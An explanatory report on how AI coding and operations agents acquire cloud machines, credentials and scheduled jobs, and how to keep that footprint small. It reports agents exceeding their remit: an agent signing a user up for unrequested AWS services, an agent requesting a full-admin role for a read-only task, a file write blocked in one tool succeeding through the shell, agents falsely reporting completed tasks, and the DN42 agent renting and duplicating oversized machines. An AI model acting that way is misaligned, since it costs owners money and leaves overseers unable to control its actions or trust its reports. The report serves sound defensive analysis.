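# Keeping a small footprint when AI agents provision cloud resources, credentials and background processes

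## How coding and operations agents acquire machines, keys and running jobs

A coding agent is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", and works on it by running commands and editing files. An operations agent does similar work on live systems, such as reading alerts, restarting services and adding capacity. Both rent computers, use passwords and keys, and start programs that keep running. They usually have permission to do so, and most of what they acquire is cheap and easy to forget. Keeping a small footprint means taking no more of these things than the task needs.

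A coding or operations agent combines a language model, which decides what to do next, with a harness, the software that runs the model's commands, requests approval and keeps records. Anthropic says of its own coding product, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The model reads the request and calls a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. This loop repeats until the task is done.

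The loop makes an agent's needs hard to list in advance. The computer scientist Ian Foster contrasts agents with older software in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026): "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Older automation also starts machines unattended, but it follows corrections that a developer wrote beforehand. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so its code doesn't show which machines or keys a task will involve.

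### From a tool call to a machine

A language model can only produce text, so it cannot rent a computer by itself. It can write a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software carries out every step after that.

Take a request for a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that a cloud company rents out by the hour or the second. The steps run roughly as follows:

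1. The model writes a command for the cloud company's command-line program.
2. The harness compares the command with its permission rules. It may ask the user, or it may pass the question to a second model. The second arrangement is Claude Code's "auto mode", which Anthropic has made the starting mode for interactive sessions.
3. The command-line program looks up a credential on the developer's computer. A credential is any key, token, password or role that lets its holder act on a system.
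4. The program sends a request under that credential to the cloud company's API, the interface through which software gives the company orders.
5. The cloud company checks that the credential allows the order, creates the machine, starts charging and returns an identifier.

Engineers call the last step provisioning, which means creating or renting a computing resource such as a machine, a database or a storage bucket. The whole event appears in the model's loop as one more line of text.

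In step 5, the cloud company checks only the credential. If the credential belongs to a developer, a request from the developer's agent can look exactly like one the developer typed. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the person who made the request, the software that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the order may all be different parties. They argue that the system must therefore establish whose authority each tool call uses and for what task, which a valid token does not do.

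Actions outside the developer's computer are also harder to undo. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, no such snapshot exists for databases, APIs or deployments. A user who rewinds a session gets the old files back, but any machine that the session rented keeps running.

### The ordinary routes

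An agent can get a resource most directly through a command-line tool the user has already signed in to. Claude Code can run any command the user could run in the same terminal, so a developer who has signed in to a cloud account has, in practice, signed in the agent too. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used agents and found that all had at least partial access to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. They write that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. Approval prompts and sandboxes (restricted environments for running code) place external limits on that authority. But in their experiments on three coding agents, a file write that the agent's file tool refused succeeded when the same agent used the shell. A limit on one tool is therefore weak evidence about what an agent can obtain.

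An infrastructure template lets a single command create many resources. The template is a file that lists the resources a system should have, and a tool such as Terraform reads the list and creates whatever is missing. The payments company Stripe offers a small-scale version, in which one command copies a starter application, installs its dependencies and provisions every service it requires. One approval can cover everything in a template, whether the agent wrote it for the task or found it in the repository. The author of an existing template may have sized it for real customers rather than for a test.

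Operations agents often run in the cloud with no person signed in. They act under a cloud role or service account, a named set of permissions that a program can take on. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes this arrangement in *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*. An agent on AWS's hosting service runs under an execution role. For a single task, it can get temporary credentials with narrower permissions, which AWS recommends should last between 15 and 60 minutes. When the agent acts for a particular user, the call includes that user's identity. AWS tells customers to follow the rule of least privilege by starting a role with no permissions and adding only what each task requires.

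A cloud machine commonly makes its role's credentials available at a fixed internal address, and programs running on the machine can request them. With a single web request, a coding agent on such a machine may be able to get the credentials of a role that somebody set up for another purpose. Recent versions of Claude Code block that request by default, along with attempts to sign in to cloud services using the machine's identity.

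Developers keep many tokens, strings that work like a password for one service, in a configuration file usually named `.env`. Auto mode lets Claude read this file and send each credential to the service it belongs to, but blocks printing a live token into the transcript. Agents need this access for tasks such as testing a payment integration, which requires the payment service's token. But a token carries whatever permissions its creator gave it, so if the developer pasted in an administrator's token to save time, the agent has administrator access too.

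Agents can also get access to resources through tool servers. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, a server offers the agent actions such as "create database" or "send message". The server often holds the credential, so the agent can use a key it never sees. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

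Claude Code can run a command in the background while it does other work. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists development servers and Terraform among the common uses. When Claude Code exits, it cleans up these background tasks on the developer's computer, but not the cloud machines that a Terraform command has already created.

A scheduled job is an instruction to run something later or repeatedly, and agents now create these on request too. In Claude Code the user can ask in plain words for a code review every morning at nine. How long the job lasts depends on where it lives:

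- A recurring job inside a session expires after seven days, and a session can hold up to 50 scheduled jobs.
- A local job in the desktop application has no such expiry. It starts a fresh session each time, provided that the application is open and the computer awake.
- A cloud job runs even with the computer off.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also lets users schedule jobs. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, users can set a custom schedule in the syntax of cron, the traditional Unix scheduler, and each run uses their default sandbox settings. Whoever approves a schedule is approving future runs, and the permissions may have changed by then. If the person who wanted the job moves on, the job can become an orphan, meaning it outlives the session or owner responsible for it.

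### Agents that open accounts and buy services

All of these routes start from an account that a person opened, but agents can now open some accounts themselves. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domain names, announced that agents could create a Cloudflare account for their user, start a paid subscription, register a domain and receive a token for deploying code. The user signs in to Stripe, which built the system with Cloudflare and confirms the user's identity. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns credentials for the agent to use. Stripe also supplies a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number, and sets a default spending limit of $100 a month for each provider. A human still has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and a user who already has an account goes through an ordinary consent screen.

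Cloudflare is one of more than 60 providers in the Stripe system, which offers services including databases, hosting and analytics. Adding a service creates the resource and writes its keys into the project's `.env` file. Other agent makers are also connecting to the system. Teknium's *Stripe Projects* describes an optional add-on that gives the Hermes agent the same abilities. Stripe reports that agents already make 70% of the requests for API resources through its command-line tool.

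How long these acquisitions last depends more on the provider's defaults than on what the agent does. Cloudflare also offers a temporary account that needs no sign-up. The agent deploys its code, and Cloudflare deletes the account after 60 minutes unless a person claims it (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*). In the Stripe system, by contrast, a link to a provider stays authorized until someone removes it. Removing a service shuts down the resource but leaves its old keys in the local file until someone deletes or refreshes them. If an agent deploys the same small website both ways and nobody steps in, the temporary Cloudflare account leaves nothing behind, while the Stripe system leaves an account, a key and possibly a monthly charge.

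### Asked for, implied, or merely possible

An agent can have permission to create a resource that the user may not want. Sometimes the user asks for the resource explicitly, as in a request to rent one machine of a particular size and install a database on it. Sometimes the user states a goal that requires a resource, as when a request to put a website online implies somewhere to host it. In other cases, nothing in the request calls for the resource, and the agent merely has the technical ability to create it.

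Smith (2026) reports an example of the last situation in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. It did, but it also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested. The story is second-hand, and Solo.io makes a tool for watching what agents do on employees' laptops, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It is technically plausible, though, because an agent with a signed-in command-line tool can do this in a few commands.

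Most acquisition is implied by the user's request rather than spelled out in it, and the new services encourage this. Cloudflare says the agent picks from a catalogue based on the user's request and preferences, and the user doesn't need to know beforehand what the catalogue contains. One of the sample requests in Stripe's documentation is "Set up the services this repo needs and explain what changed." A user who types that has agreed to an outcome but left the agent to decide how many machines to use, how large they should be, what each key can access and when everything ends.

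An agent can choose the wrong permissions even when the purpose of a request is clear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to provision read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, and the reviewing model blocked it.

Approval prompts show the user each command before it runs, but Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of them. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. That is a strong result for automated review of dangerous commands, but it doesn't show that such review prevents needless acquisition. The blocks that Anthropic documents for auto mode mostly concern destruction,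 data exposure and permission grants, and none concerns renting more machines than a test requires. That is left to a general rule against going beyond the user's request, which can cover it only if the request gives some hint of how much is enough.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. They seem far more willing to object to a proposed course of action than to a single command in the middle of one.

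### An invented example: the load test

The following example is invented and uses round prices. A developer at an online shop asks an agent to load-test the checkout service, which means sending it large numbers of artificial orders to find out when it starts to fail. The developer doesn't mention machines, data, keys or schedules, and the agent acquires four things.

| What the agent acquires | Route | Connection to the request |
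|---|---|---|
| Three virtual machines, at $0.40 an hour each | Cloud command-line tool, signed in as the developer | Implied: the artificial orders have to come from somewhere |
| A copy of the shop's database | Infrastructure template in the repository | Implied, less firmly: test orders should stay out of the real records, but made-up data might have served |
| A token with write access | Issued by the shop's own system, using a key from `.env` | Implied: a checkout test has to place orders. How far the token should reach is open |
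| A nightly job that repeats the test | Scheduler | Merely possible: the developer asked for one test |

Every step is authorized, and a reasonable engineer might have taken most of them. The three machines together cost $1.20 an hour. If the agent shuts them down after a two-hour test, they cost $2.40. If the agent reports its results and nobody remembers the machines for 30 days, they cost $864, not counting storage for the database copy. The token also still works, and the job still runs every night.

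## What an agent's footprint is and when it is larger than the task needs

The load-test agent's footprint consisted of the machines, database copy, token and nightly job it acquired. An agent's footprint is everything it holds or leaves in place because of a task, including compute, credentials, and running or scheduled jobs. Excess is the part of the footprint that the task did not need, given what the agent could know at the time. Excess becomes accumulation when it persists or grows across tasks because nobody releases it. If the developer orders ten load tests over a month and each one leaves two surplus machines running, the shop ends up with 20 surplus machines, which cost $192 a day at the example's prices.

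### Quantity, reach and lifetime

Quantity is the number and size of the things an agent holds. Reach is what those things let whoever holds them read, change or approve. Lifetime is how long they last, including any time after the agent stops using them.

Reach is the hardest of these to see. A cloud company can answer the same authorized request with a machine that can read a single folder or one with much broader permissions. As Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, the two transaction records can be identical. Reach can also be indirect. Blockchain Commons, which publishes software design principles, uses "least authority" for a rule that also counts permissions a user could gain through other means, such as the programs they can run. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) adds the case of a gatekeeper agent, which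 cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. Reviewers who check the agent's permissions one by one may find nothing alarming.

Counting items is a poor way to measure an agent's footprint, because one administrator key can do more harm than fifty small machines. At $0.40 an hour each, the machines cost $20 an hour, somebody will notice them on the bill, and deleting them fixes the problem. The key is free and doesn't appear on the bill, but its holder can create fifty machines, delete the shop's database, or issue new keys that still work after the first one expires.

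*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) comes closest to combining everything about an agent's footprint into one number. It proposes a score that grows with each minute an agent holds authority above a small baseline. It suggests a weight of 1 for reading a resource, 3 for writing to it and 9 for administering it, and multiplies the total as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of powers. In the paper's illustration, an agent fixing a failed software build reads the code for six minutes, adds write access for six more, and scores 93. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have scored 240.

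That cost accounts for lifetime well, but its weights involve judgement. Before any multiplier, ten read permissions have a higher total cost than one admin permission, and an owner might reasonably want the opposite order. The cost is a signal that administrators define so that an agent can compare its alternatives, and Parkinson and colleagues say explicitly that it is neither an objective measure of privilege nor an estimate of loss.

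Other single numbers leave out something that matters here:

- Parisel scores how far apart two resources sit in an organisation's hierarchy, with a multiplier of up to 2 for sensitivity. If only the company as a whole contains both, the score before the multiplier is 0.5, and if they share a division one level down, it is 0.125. Reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero, because both actions concern the same resource.
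- Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate how much an agent's actions influence future states of its environment. Their measure correlates strongly with task performance, so a low score could mean an incompetent agent as easily as a frugal one. It also reflects what the agent usually does, so an administrator key that sits unused would barely affect it.

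A related result about power gives a more general reason to doubt that a perfect formula exists. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats power as something useful for a wide range of goals, and proves that some options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. Footprints pose a simpler version of this problem, because whether a small machine for a month is "less" than a large machine for an hour depends on what the owner is worried about.

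Quantity, reach and lifetime are safer to compare separately. One footprint is smaller than another if it is smaller in at least one of these properties and no larger in the others. If one footprint is smaller in one property but larger in another, a person or a written policy has to choose between the two footprints.

### The principle of least privilege

The idea that a program should hold no more privileges than its job requires long predates the cloud. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer wanted Multics, an early operating system shared by many people, to be simple enough for someone to certify as secure, and every possible connection between two programs was one more thing to check. He found no case in which the principle seriously conflicted with what the system had to do. Most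 violations seemed to occur where no other principle gave guidance, or "in the name of short-term programming convenience". A developer who pastes an administrator's token into a `.env` file violates the principle for the same convenience.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its standard wording in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also wanted fewer privileged programs to interact, so that there would be fewer to audit after a privilege was misused. Both reasons apply even if an agent is careless rather than malicious. Saltzer and Schroeder presented this as one of eight design principles and said that the principles work best as warnings, not as absolute rules. A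 violation is a sign of possible trouble, and the designer should check whether the trouble matters. An agent's excess footprint should be treated the same way.

The 1975 sentence covers privileges but not machines or time, which later definitions add. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has several definitions of *least privilege*, and two of them limit "system resources" as well as authorizations to the minimum. A textbook chapter, *Design Principles* (2002), adds that a program which needs extra rights for one action should give them up immediately afterwards. For example, a mail server should lose access to a message file as soon as it has finished writing it. The chapter also says that most systems lack permissions fine enough to apply the principle precisely.

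Organisations have rarely set permissions task by task. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can in principle read it and work out which permissions the agent needs when someone assigns the work.

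Working out what a task needs is hard because an agent has no fixed purpose to check those needs against, only the latest request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Within GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent's needs change, and by then it may have read text from strangers that could mislead it. Resetting the agent would be secure but would erase what it has learned.

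Giving an agent too little access is also a failure. Surapani and colleagues argue that a least-privilege system should be measured by its wrongful refusals and the burden it puts on users, as well as the attacks it prevents. A rule that stops the load-test agent from placing artificial orders would shrink its footprint, but it would also stop the agent from running the developer's load test.

### Permissions, side effects, cost and power-seeking

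An agent's permissions are what it is allowed to do, and its footprint is what it takes up or leaves behind. An operations agent might have a standing role that allows it to start a hundred machines. If it only reads one log and starts nothing, its role is broad but the task has added nothing to its footprint. Withdrawing an agent's permissions doesn't remove its footprint either, because the machines it has already rented keep running.

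A side effect is something the agent changed without needing to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus and should avoid deleting files unnecessarily. Side effects differ from footprint. An agent that deletes the wrong database table and then exits has done serious harm, but it keeps no resources or access. Leaving an unused administrator key in a file changes almost nothing, yet it gives the agent a very large footprint because the key grants such broad access.

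Cost is not a reliable measure of footprint, as Zhu and Wang illustrate with three cases. In the first, an agent with $20 to spend on one isolated, read-only machine pays the right price to the right seller but receives a machine with an administrator credential. In the second, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers when the limit is one, and pays nothing. In the third, an agent gets a refund for a purchase, but the credential that came with it still works. Conversely, a large calculation might cost hundreds of dollars in an afternoon, yet need every machine it used and leave nothing running.

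*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned tasks require, so it overlaps with excess by definition. But the underlying concern is a pattern of acquisition for later advantage, and a list of what an agent holds can show excess without showing that motive. A machine that an agent forgot to shut down is excess, but it gives the agent no advantage, since the agent may have no record that the machine exists. An agent that keeps one read-only key because the key might help with some later goal has a tiny footprint but a much more worrying reason for it.

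### A formal test, and an extension of it

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes the question "Did the task need this?" more precise by comparing the tool an agent chose with the tools it passed over. In one example, the agent has to answer a question about a user's calendar. It can use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that searches the user's whole workspace, including email and files. An agent that picks the workspace tool gets the right answer but uses broader access than the task needs.

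In their notation, *p(t)* is the privilege level of a tool *t*. For a task *x*, *S(x)* is the set of tools that are sufficient to complete it. At step *i*, *U<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the subset of those sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out. Choosing a tool *h* is over-privileged if

*there is some tool l in U<sub>i</sub>(x) with p(l) < p(h).*

A choice is over-privileged if a sufficient, lower-privilege option is still available. The subscript *i* matters because whether a choice is over-privileged can change as the agent learns. An agent may go wrong by starting with the powerful tool or by switching to it too early. For instance, a connection error does not show that the narrow tool cannot do the job, so the agent should retry it or try another narrow tool before switching. Most of the eleven models Yang and colleagues tested failed to do this in a noticeable share of cases.

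The researchers could apply the test cleanly because they built each task with six tools, any of which was sufficient. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this. Real tasks come with no such guarantee. Yang and colleagues also study only the choice between tools. One of their risk categories, "temporal persistence", covers permanent changes where temporary ones would do, but their formula has no separate term for time or for the number of machines.

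This report extends Yang and colleagues' test to cover machine size and lifetime by comparing options that each have a quantity, a reach and a lifetime, instead of comparing tools. A choice is excessive if the agent has not ruled out another sufficient option that is no larger in any of these and smaller in at least one. Yang and colleagues can rank any two tools because each has a single privilege level. The extended test cannot rank two options when each is smaller than the other in some respect, so it gives no verdict on those pairs.

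"Ruled out" also needs a looser meaning for machines. In the benchmark, any narrow tool that the agent has not tried still counts as open. Under that rule, an agent would have to start every job with one tiny machine and add capacity only after each failure. A measurement or a sound estimate should be enough to rule out a smaller option.

Suppose the developer wants the checkout tested at 1,500 orders a second, and each machine can send 500. Three machines would do, and the agent rents five. The three-machine option uses the same kind of machine with the same permissions for the same two hours, so it is smaller in quantity and equal in everything else. Whether the agent had grounds to rule it out depends on what it knew:

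- If the agent simply guessed, the two extra machines were excess from the beginning. It could have run one machine for a minute, at a cost of less than a cent, and measured the rate.
- If the testing tool's documentation gave a rate of 300 orders a second, five machines was the right estimate. The first minute of the test then shows a rate of 500, and from that point two of the machines are excess. The agent did nothing wrong in renting them, but it should release them.

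The two machines add $1.60 to a two-hour test but $576 if left running for 30 days, so starting too many machines matters far less than later failing to shut them down. A token that expired with the test would have worked as well as one that never expires. The nightly job is the clearest excess, because the request did not need one.

### Needed compared with what?

All of this depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare what the agent took. Krakovna and colleagues studied baselines for measuring side effects, and the difficulties they found also apply to footprints.

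One obvious baseline for measuring an agent's footprint is the state of the world when the agent started. "Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" gives a counterexample set in a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. A customer is about to eat a dish, which is an irreversible change, so an agent that must preserve the starting state takes the dish off the belt. In a cloud account, a machine that a colleague started that afternoon would count toward the load-test agent's footprint under the same baseline, and the agent might delete it to make that footprint smaller.

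Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Using it avoids penalizing the agent for other people's actions, but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another toy environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed because the vase would have broken without the agent. An operations agent would be making the same mistake if it restarted a failed server, reported success and switched the server off again.

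Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and to project both cases forward so that delayed effects count. The projection is useful for scheduled jobs, which change almost nothing on the day an agent creates them.

Comparing the result with what would exist if the agent had done nothing is a good way to measure its footprint, since the difference is what exists because of the agent. Measuring excess requires a different baseline, because doing nothing doesn't complete the task and even the three necessary machines would count as excess. The right baseline is the smallest sufficient option that the agent could have identified. That still leaves open what the agent could have known, how reliable an option must be to count as sufficient, and which task counts.

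An agent's footprint should be judged by what the agent knew, or could easily have found out, when it acted. Suppose a developer orders a load test of a checkout, the agent starts three machines, and the checkout fails at 400 orders a second. One machine could have sent that many, but the developer ordered the test because nobody knew where the checkout would fail. If agents were judged by hindsight, they would be penalised for every precaution that turned out not to matter and would learn to gamble. The standard has to include what the agent could easily have found out, because otherwise agents would be rewarded for not checking. The agent should check more carefully when the item it creates could affect many other systems or has no expiry. Hindsight is still useful for the next task. If the developer repeats the test before anyone has fixed the checkout, the agent no longer has a reason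 to start with three machines.

**Reliability.** The cheapest method that might work is not always reliable enough. Suppose, with invented figures again, that each machine has a 1% chance of failing during the test. All three then survive about 97% of the time. With a fourth machine, at least three survive about 99.9% of the time, and a fifth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Three machines are enough if a failed test means another $2.40 and a two-hour wait, but the task needs the fourth if the team has only one chance to run the test before a big sale. A fifth is hard to defend in either case. Renting a replacement when a machine fails often leaves a smaller footprint than holding a spare.

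The method with less reach can also be less reliable. Using made-up orders would spare the agent from copying the shop's database, but it might miss a fault that only real, messy records trigger. Because the two methods are not equally sufficient, the agent should tell the developer what each involves rather than automatically choose the one with less reach.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that first has to summarise issues, which requires only read access, and is then asked to fix a failed build, which requires write access. Holding write access from the start would save a request. But almost any machine or key would be useful for some later task, so if an agent could count tasks it merely imagines, nothing it held would ever be excess. That general usefulness is also why theorists expect agents with very different goals to want power.

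A series of tasks should therefore count only if the user or owner has established it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest an audit that proposes that the owner make a permission permanent when it turns up in a set share of the agent's recent tasks, and remove a permanent permission when it goes unused for long enough. They caution that frequent use is evidence that the agent needs the permission, but not that holding it all the time is safe.

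### Caches, rollback keys and welcome extras

A cache is a stored copy of something that would take time to fetch or build again. Agents produce many of them, and deleting them all has a downside. Foster notes that ending an agent can discard learned strategies, context and unfinished plans that were worth keeping. After the load test, the agent might leave behind a folder of downloaded public software packages and the copy of the shop's database. Both would speed up another test, but strictly they are excess once the test is over, unless the developer has said that more tests will follow. If we treat excess as a warning, though, the database copy is much more concerning because it contains customers' records. The packages take up a little disk space and give nobody access to anything. An agent can reasonably leave the packages to expire after a week without use, but it should delete the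 database copy or ask about it.

A rollback key is a credential for restoring the previous version of a system if the new one fails. Suppose an agent deploys a fix to the checkout and keeps such a key for a day, but never needs it. A careful team doesn't regard a deployment as finished until the new version has run for a while, and the key was insurance for that period. An audit that looks only at use would still flag it. The key passes the test if it can restore only the checkout and expires at the end of the day. An administrator key could also restore the checkout, but it would fail the test because it allows much more than that. Parkinson and colleagues want agents to see a running cost for authority they hold but aren't using, which would put pressure on an agent to drop the rollback key too early. An owner who wants the insurance would have to budget for it.

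The hardest case is an extra that the user would have wanted. An agent repairs the checkout and then, unasked, schedules a job that checks it every five minutes and sends an alert if it fails. Azarm and colleagues treat installing monitoring unprompted as fundamentally different from installing it on instruction, though they also found that their automated judges flagged too much, because what a task requires is often ambiguous. Under the definition here, the job is excess even if the developer is grateful for it, because the repair did not need it and the agent could have taken the smaller option of finishing the repair and offering to set up monitoring. An ignored offer leaves nothing running, whereas the job needs an owner, a credential and someone to receive the alerts.

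This would be fussy for a team that monitors every service, but such a team can write a rule once that every repair includes monitoring, which makes monitoring part of what the task needs. Without such a rule, the agent is guessing what the developer would like, and if it guesses wrong, the developer may not find out until the alerts start arriving.

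## Compute: how much the agent provisions and how spending is bounded

Compute, meaning rented machines and the services that run on them, is the part of an agent's footprint that appears on a bill. This makes it the easiest part to measure, but the bill can arrive too late to prevent overspending. In May 2026, an agent with access to an AWS account reportedly spent $6,531.30 in about a day while preparing to scan a hobby network.

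### The DN42 case

DN42 is a private network where hobbyists practise the routing techniques that the internet relies on. Most connect from small, cheap virtual servers. To join, a newcomer reads a guide and proposes a change to a shared registry, and volunteers review the change.

On 9 May a user called JertLinc3522 skipped the guide and opened a support request. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message, in which the sender claimed to be "a friendly AI agent" working for someone who wanted an index of the network. The agent asked an administrator to register it because its instructions stopped it from writing code in repositories, and it gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers sent it to the guide and told it to ask its owner for permission to write code.

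The agent came back the same day with a proposed registry change and a plan. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a retelling of Lan Tian's post, the plan was to scan an entire block of addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five large machines with 48 virtual processors each for this, plus load balancers and some on-demand functions. The agent then deployed the same template repeatedly, creating duplicates.

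The agent could not start scanning until the volunteers accepted its registration. While they discussed the registration, the agent told them the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Some participants responded by trying to waste its money. They asked it for pointless calculations, and one directed it to a web page of generated nonsense.

The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, complaining about the charges on their card. On 10 May, someone claiming to be the operator emailed the DN42 mailing list asking for cryptocurrency donations towards a bill of $6,531.30. The participants refused. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

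Lan Tian and the other participants saw the messages but had no access to the AWS account. They knew about the machines only from the agent and about the bill only from the operator, and neither source is fully reliable. In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had shell access, several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One DN42 participant suspected a scam on the first day, and the later request for cryptocurrency does not rule that out. The exact amount of the bill is therefore uncertain. The sequence of mistakes is still instructive, because an agent with a signed-in cloud account could make all of them in a few commands.

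### From a bad estimate to a large bill

The agent's first mistake was choosing machines without working out how big the job was. The address block it wanted to scan, fd00::/8, contains 2<sup>120</sup> addresses, or about 10<sup>36</sup>. At 100 gigabits per second, with the smallest possible probes, the agent could test roughly 145 million addresses a second. A single standard subnet has 2<sup>64</sup> addresses, so scanning one would take about 4,000 years, and the block contains 72 quadrillion such subnets. A DN42 participant's rough calculation in the chat also came to thousands of years.

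Adding machines could not fix this. The agent needed a shorter list of addresses, such as those of the networks participants had registered. InfoQ reports community estimates that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the workload. By the test in the previous section, the five machines were excess from the start, because a much smaller option was available and the agent could have found it with a minute of arithmetic. The large machines would also have done the job worse. Participants' connections ran at 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, so a full-speed scan could have knocked participants off the network.

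The deadline doesn't justify the size either, because the agent had about a week, which is plenty of time for a slow scan from one small server. The deadline may have made the agent hurry to get the machines ready, but they were no use until the volunteers approved the registration. An agent that needs somebody else's approval should get it before renting anything that charges by the hour.

Nobody with control of the account seems to have reviewed the plan. The operator approved the agent's request to write to a repository, but the request didn't include the size of the machines. The volunteers saw the plan and objected, but they couldn't switch anything off.

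Repeated deployment then multiplied the mistake. Machines of this type list for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, depending on the region, so five would cost $240 to $360 a day, a small fraction of the reported $6,531 bill. One participant complained of "30 aws servers", which would fit six copies of a five-machine template, but even 30 machines would cost only $1,440 to $2,160 a day. If the reported bill is right, the rest came from more copies or from other charges, such as load balancers and outgoing traffic. Lan Tian describes an effort to waste the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for by the gigabyte, so participants may have caused some of the bill.

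### Idempotency: repeating a request without a second copy

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Make sure that three machines with these names exist" is idempotent, but "start three machines" isn't, because repeating it starts three more.

The difference matters when a request is interrupted. Suppose the load-test agent asks for three machines and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the request failed or only the reply was lost. If the first request worked and the agent sends the same plain request again, it will have six machines.

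If this happens four times in a row, the agent has 15 machines costing $6 an hour instead of $1.20. It may have the identifiers of only the last three, in which case it deletes those after the test, truthfully reports that it has deleted the machines it knows about, and leaves the other 12 running at $115.20 a day.

Cloud companies have offered ways to avoid this problem for years. One is an idempotency token, a unique string that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same token, the provider returns the result of the first and creates nothing new. Another is an infrastructure template, which is applied by a tool that creates only the resources missing from its own record.

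Both methods work only if the caller identifies the same piece of work in the same way each time, which agents may not do. An ordinary program retries a request by sending an exact copy, including the token, but a language model writes the command again and may well use a new token or name. CloudFormation, the AWS template service that the DN42 agent used, identifies each deployment by name and rejects a new deployment whose name is already in use. An agent that works around the error by adding "-v2" to the name creates a complete second copy. Terraform keeps its record in a state file, so an agent that starts again in a new folder without that file can also duplicate everything. InfoQ does not explain which of these the DN42 agent did.

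The harness is a better place than the model to fix this. It can derive the name and the token from the task number, so that every attempt at task 4182 requests the same `loadtest-4182` machines however the model words the command. It can also make the agent list existing resources before creating any, but this check alone isn't enough when two agents are working at once, because both can find nothing and then create the same resources.

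Idempotency does not limit how much an agent provisions. Even if the DN42 agent had deployed its template perfectly, it would still have had five large machines it did not need.

### Why a budget alert arrives too late

Many owners rely on budget alerts, which the cloud company sends when spending passes a chosen amount. According to InfoQ, these alerts work badly for agents on AWS because AWS Budgets, the service that sends them, relies on cost data that can lag behind actual use by up to 24 hours.

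The amount an owner loses between crossing the limit and stopping the agent is roughly

*loss = r × (d + h)*

where *r* is the spending rate per hour, *d* is the delay before the alert arrives and *h* is the time a person takes to react. The DN42 bill averages out at about $272 an hour, although the real rate presumably rose as the copies piled up. At that average, spending would have passed a $50 limit after 11 minutes. With a 24-hour delay, the alert would have arrived when the total was about $6,580, by which time the operator had already shut the agent down.

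The same delay is harmless for the three load-test machines, because a full day's lag at $1.20 an hour costs $28.80. Budget alerts work well for spending at that pace, which is typical when a person forgets to shut down a machine.

An owner can reduce either part of the formula. CloudTrail, the AWS service that records API requests, logs a machine's launch within minutes, long before its cost appears in the billing data. If an alert on large launches took ten minutes to arrive and the operator took an hour to respond, the loss at the DN42 rate would be about $317. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends combining launch alerts with rules that block expensive machine types, and keeping budget alerts as a backup. Blocking expensive machines reduces *r*, so a slow alert or response loses less money.

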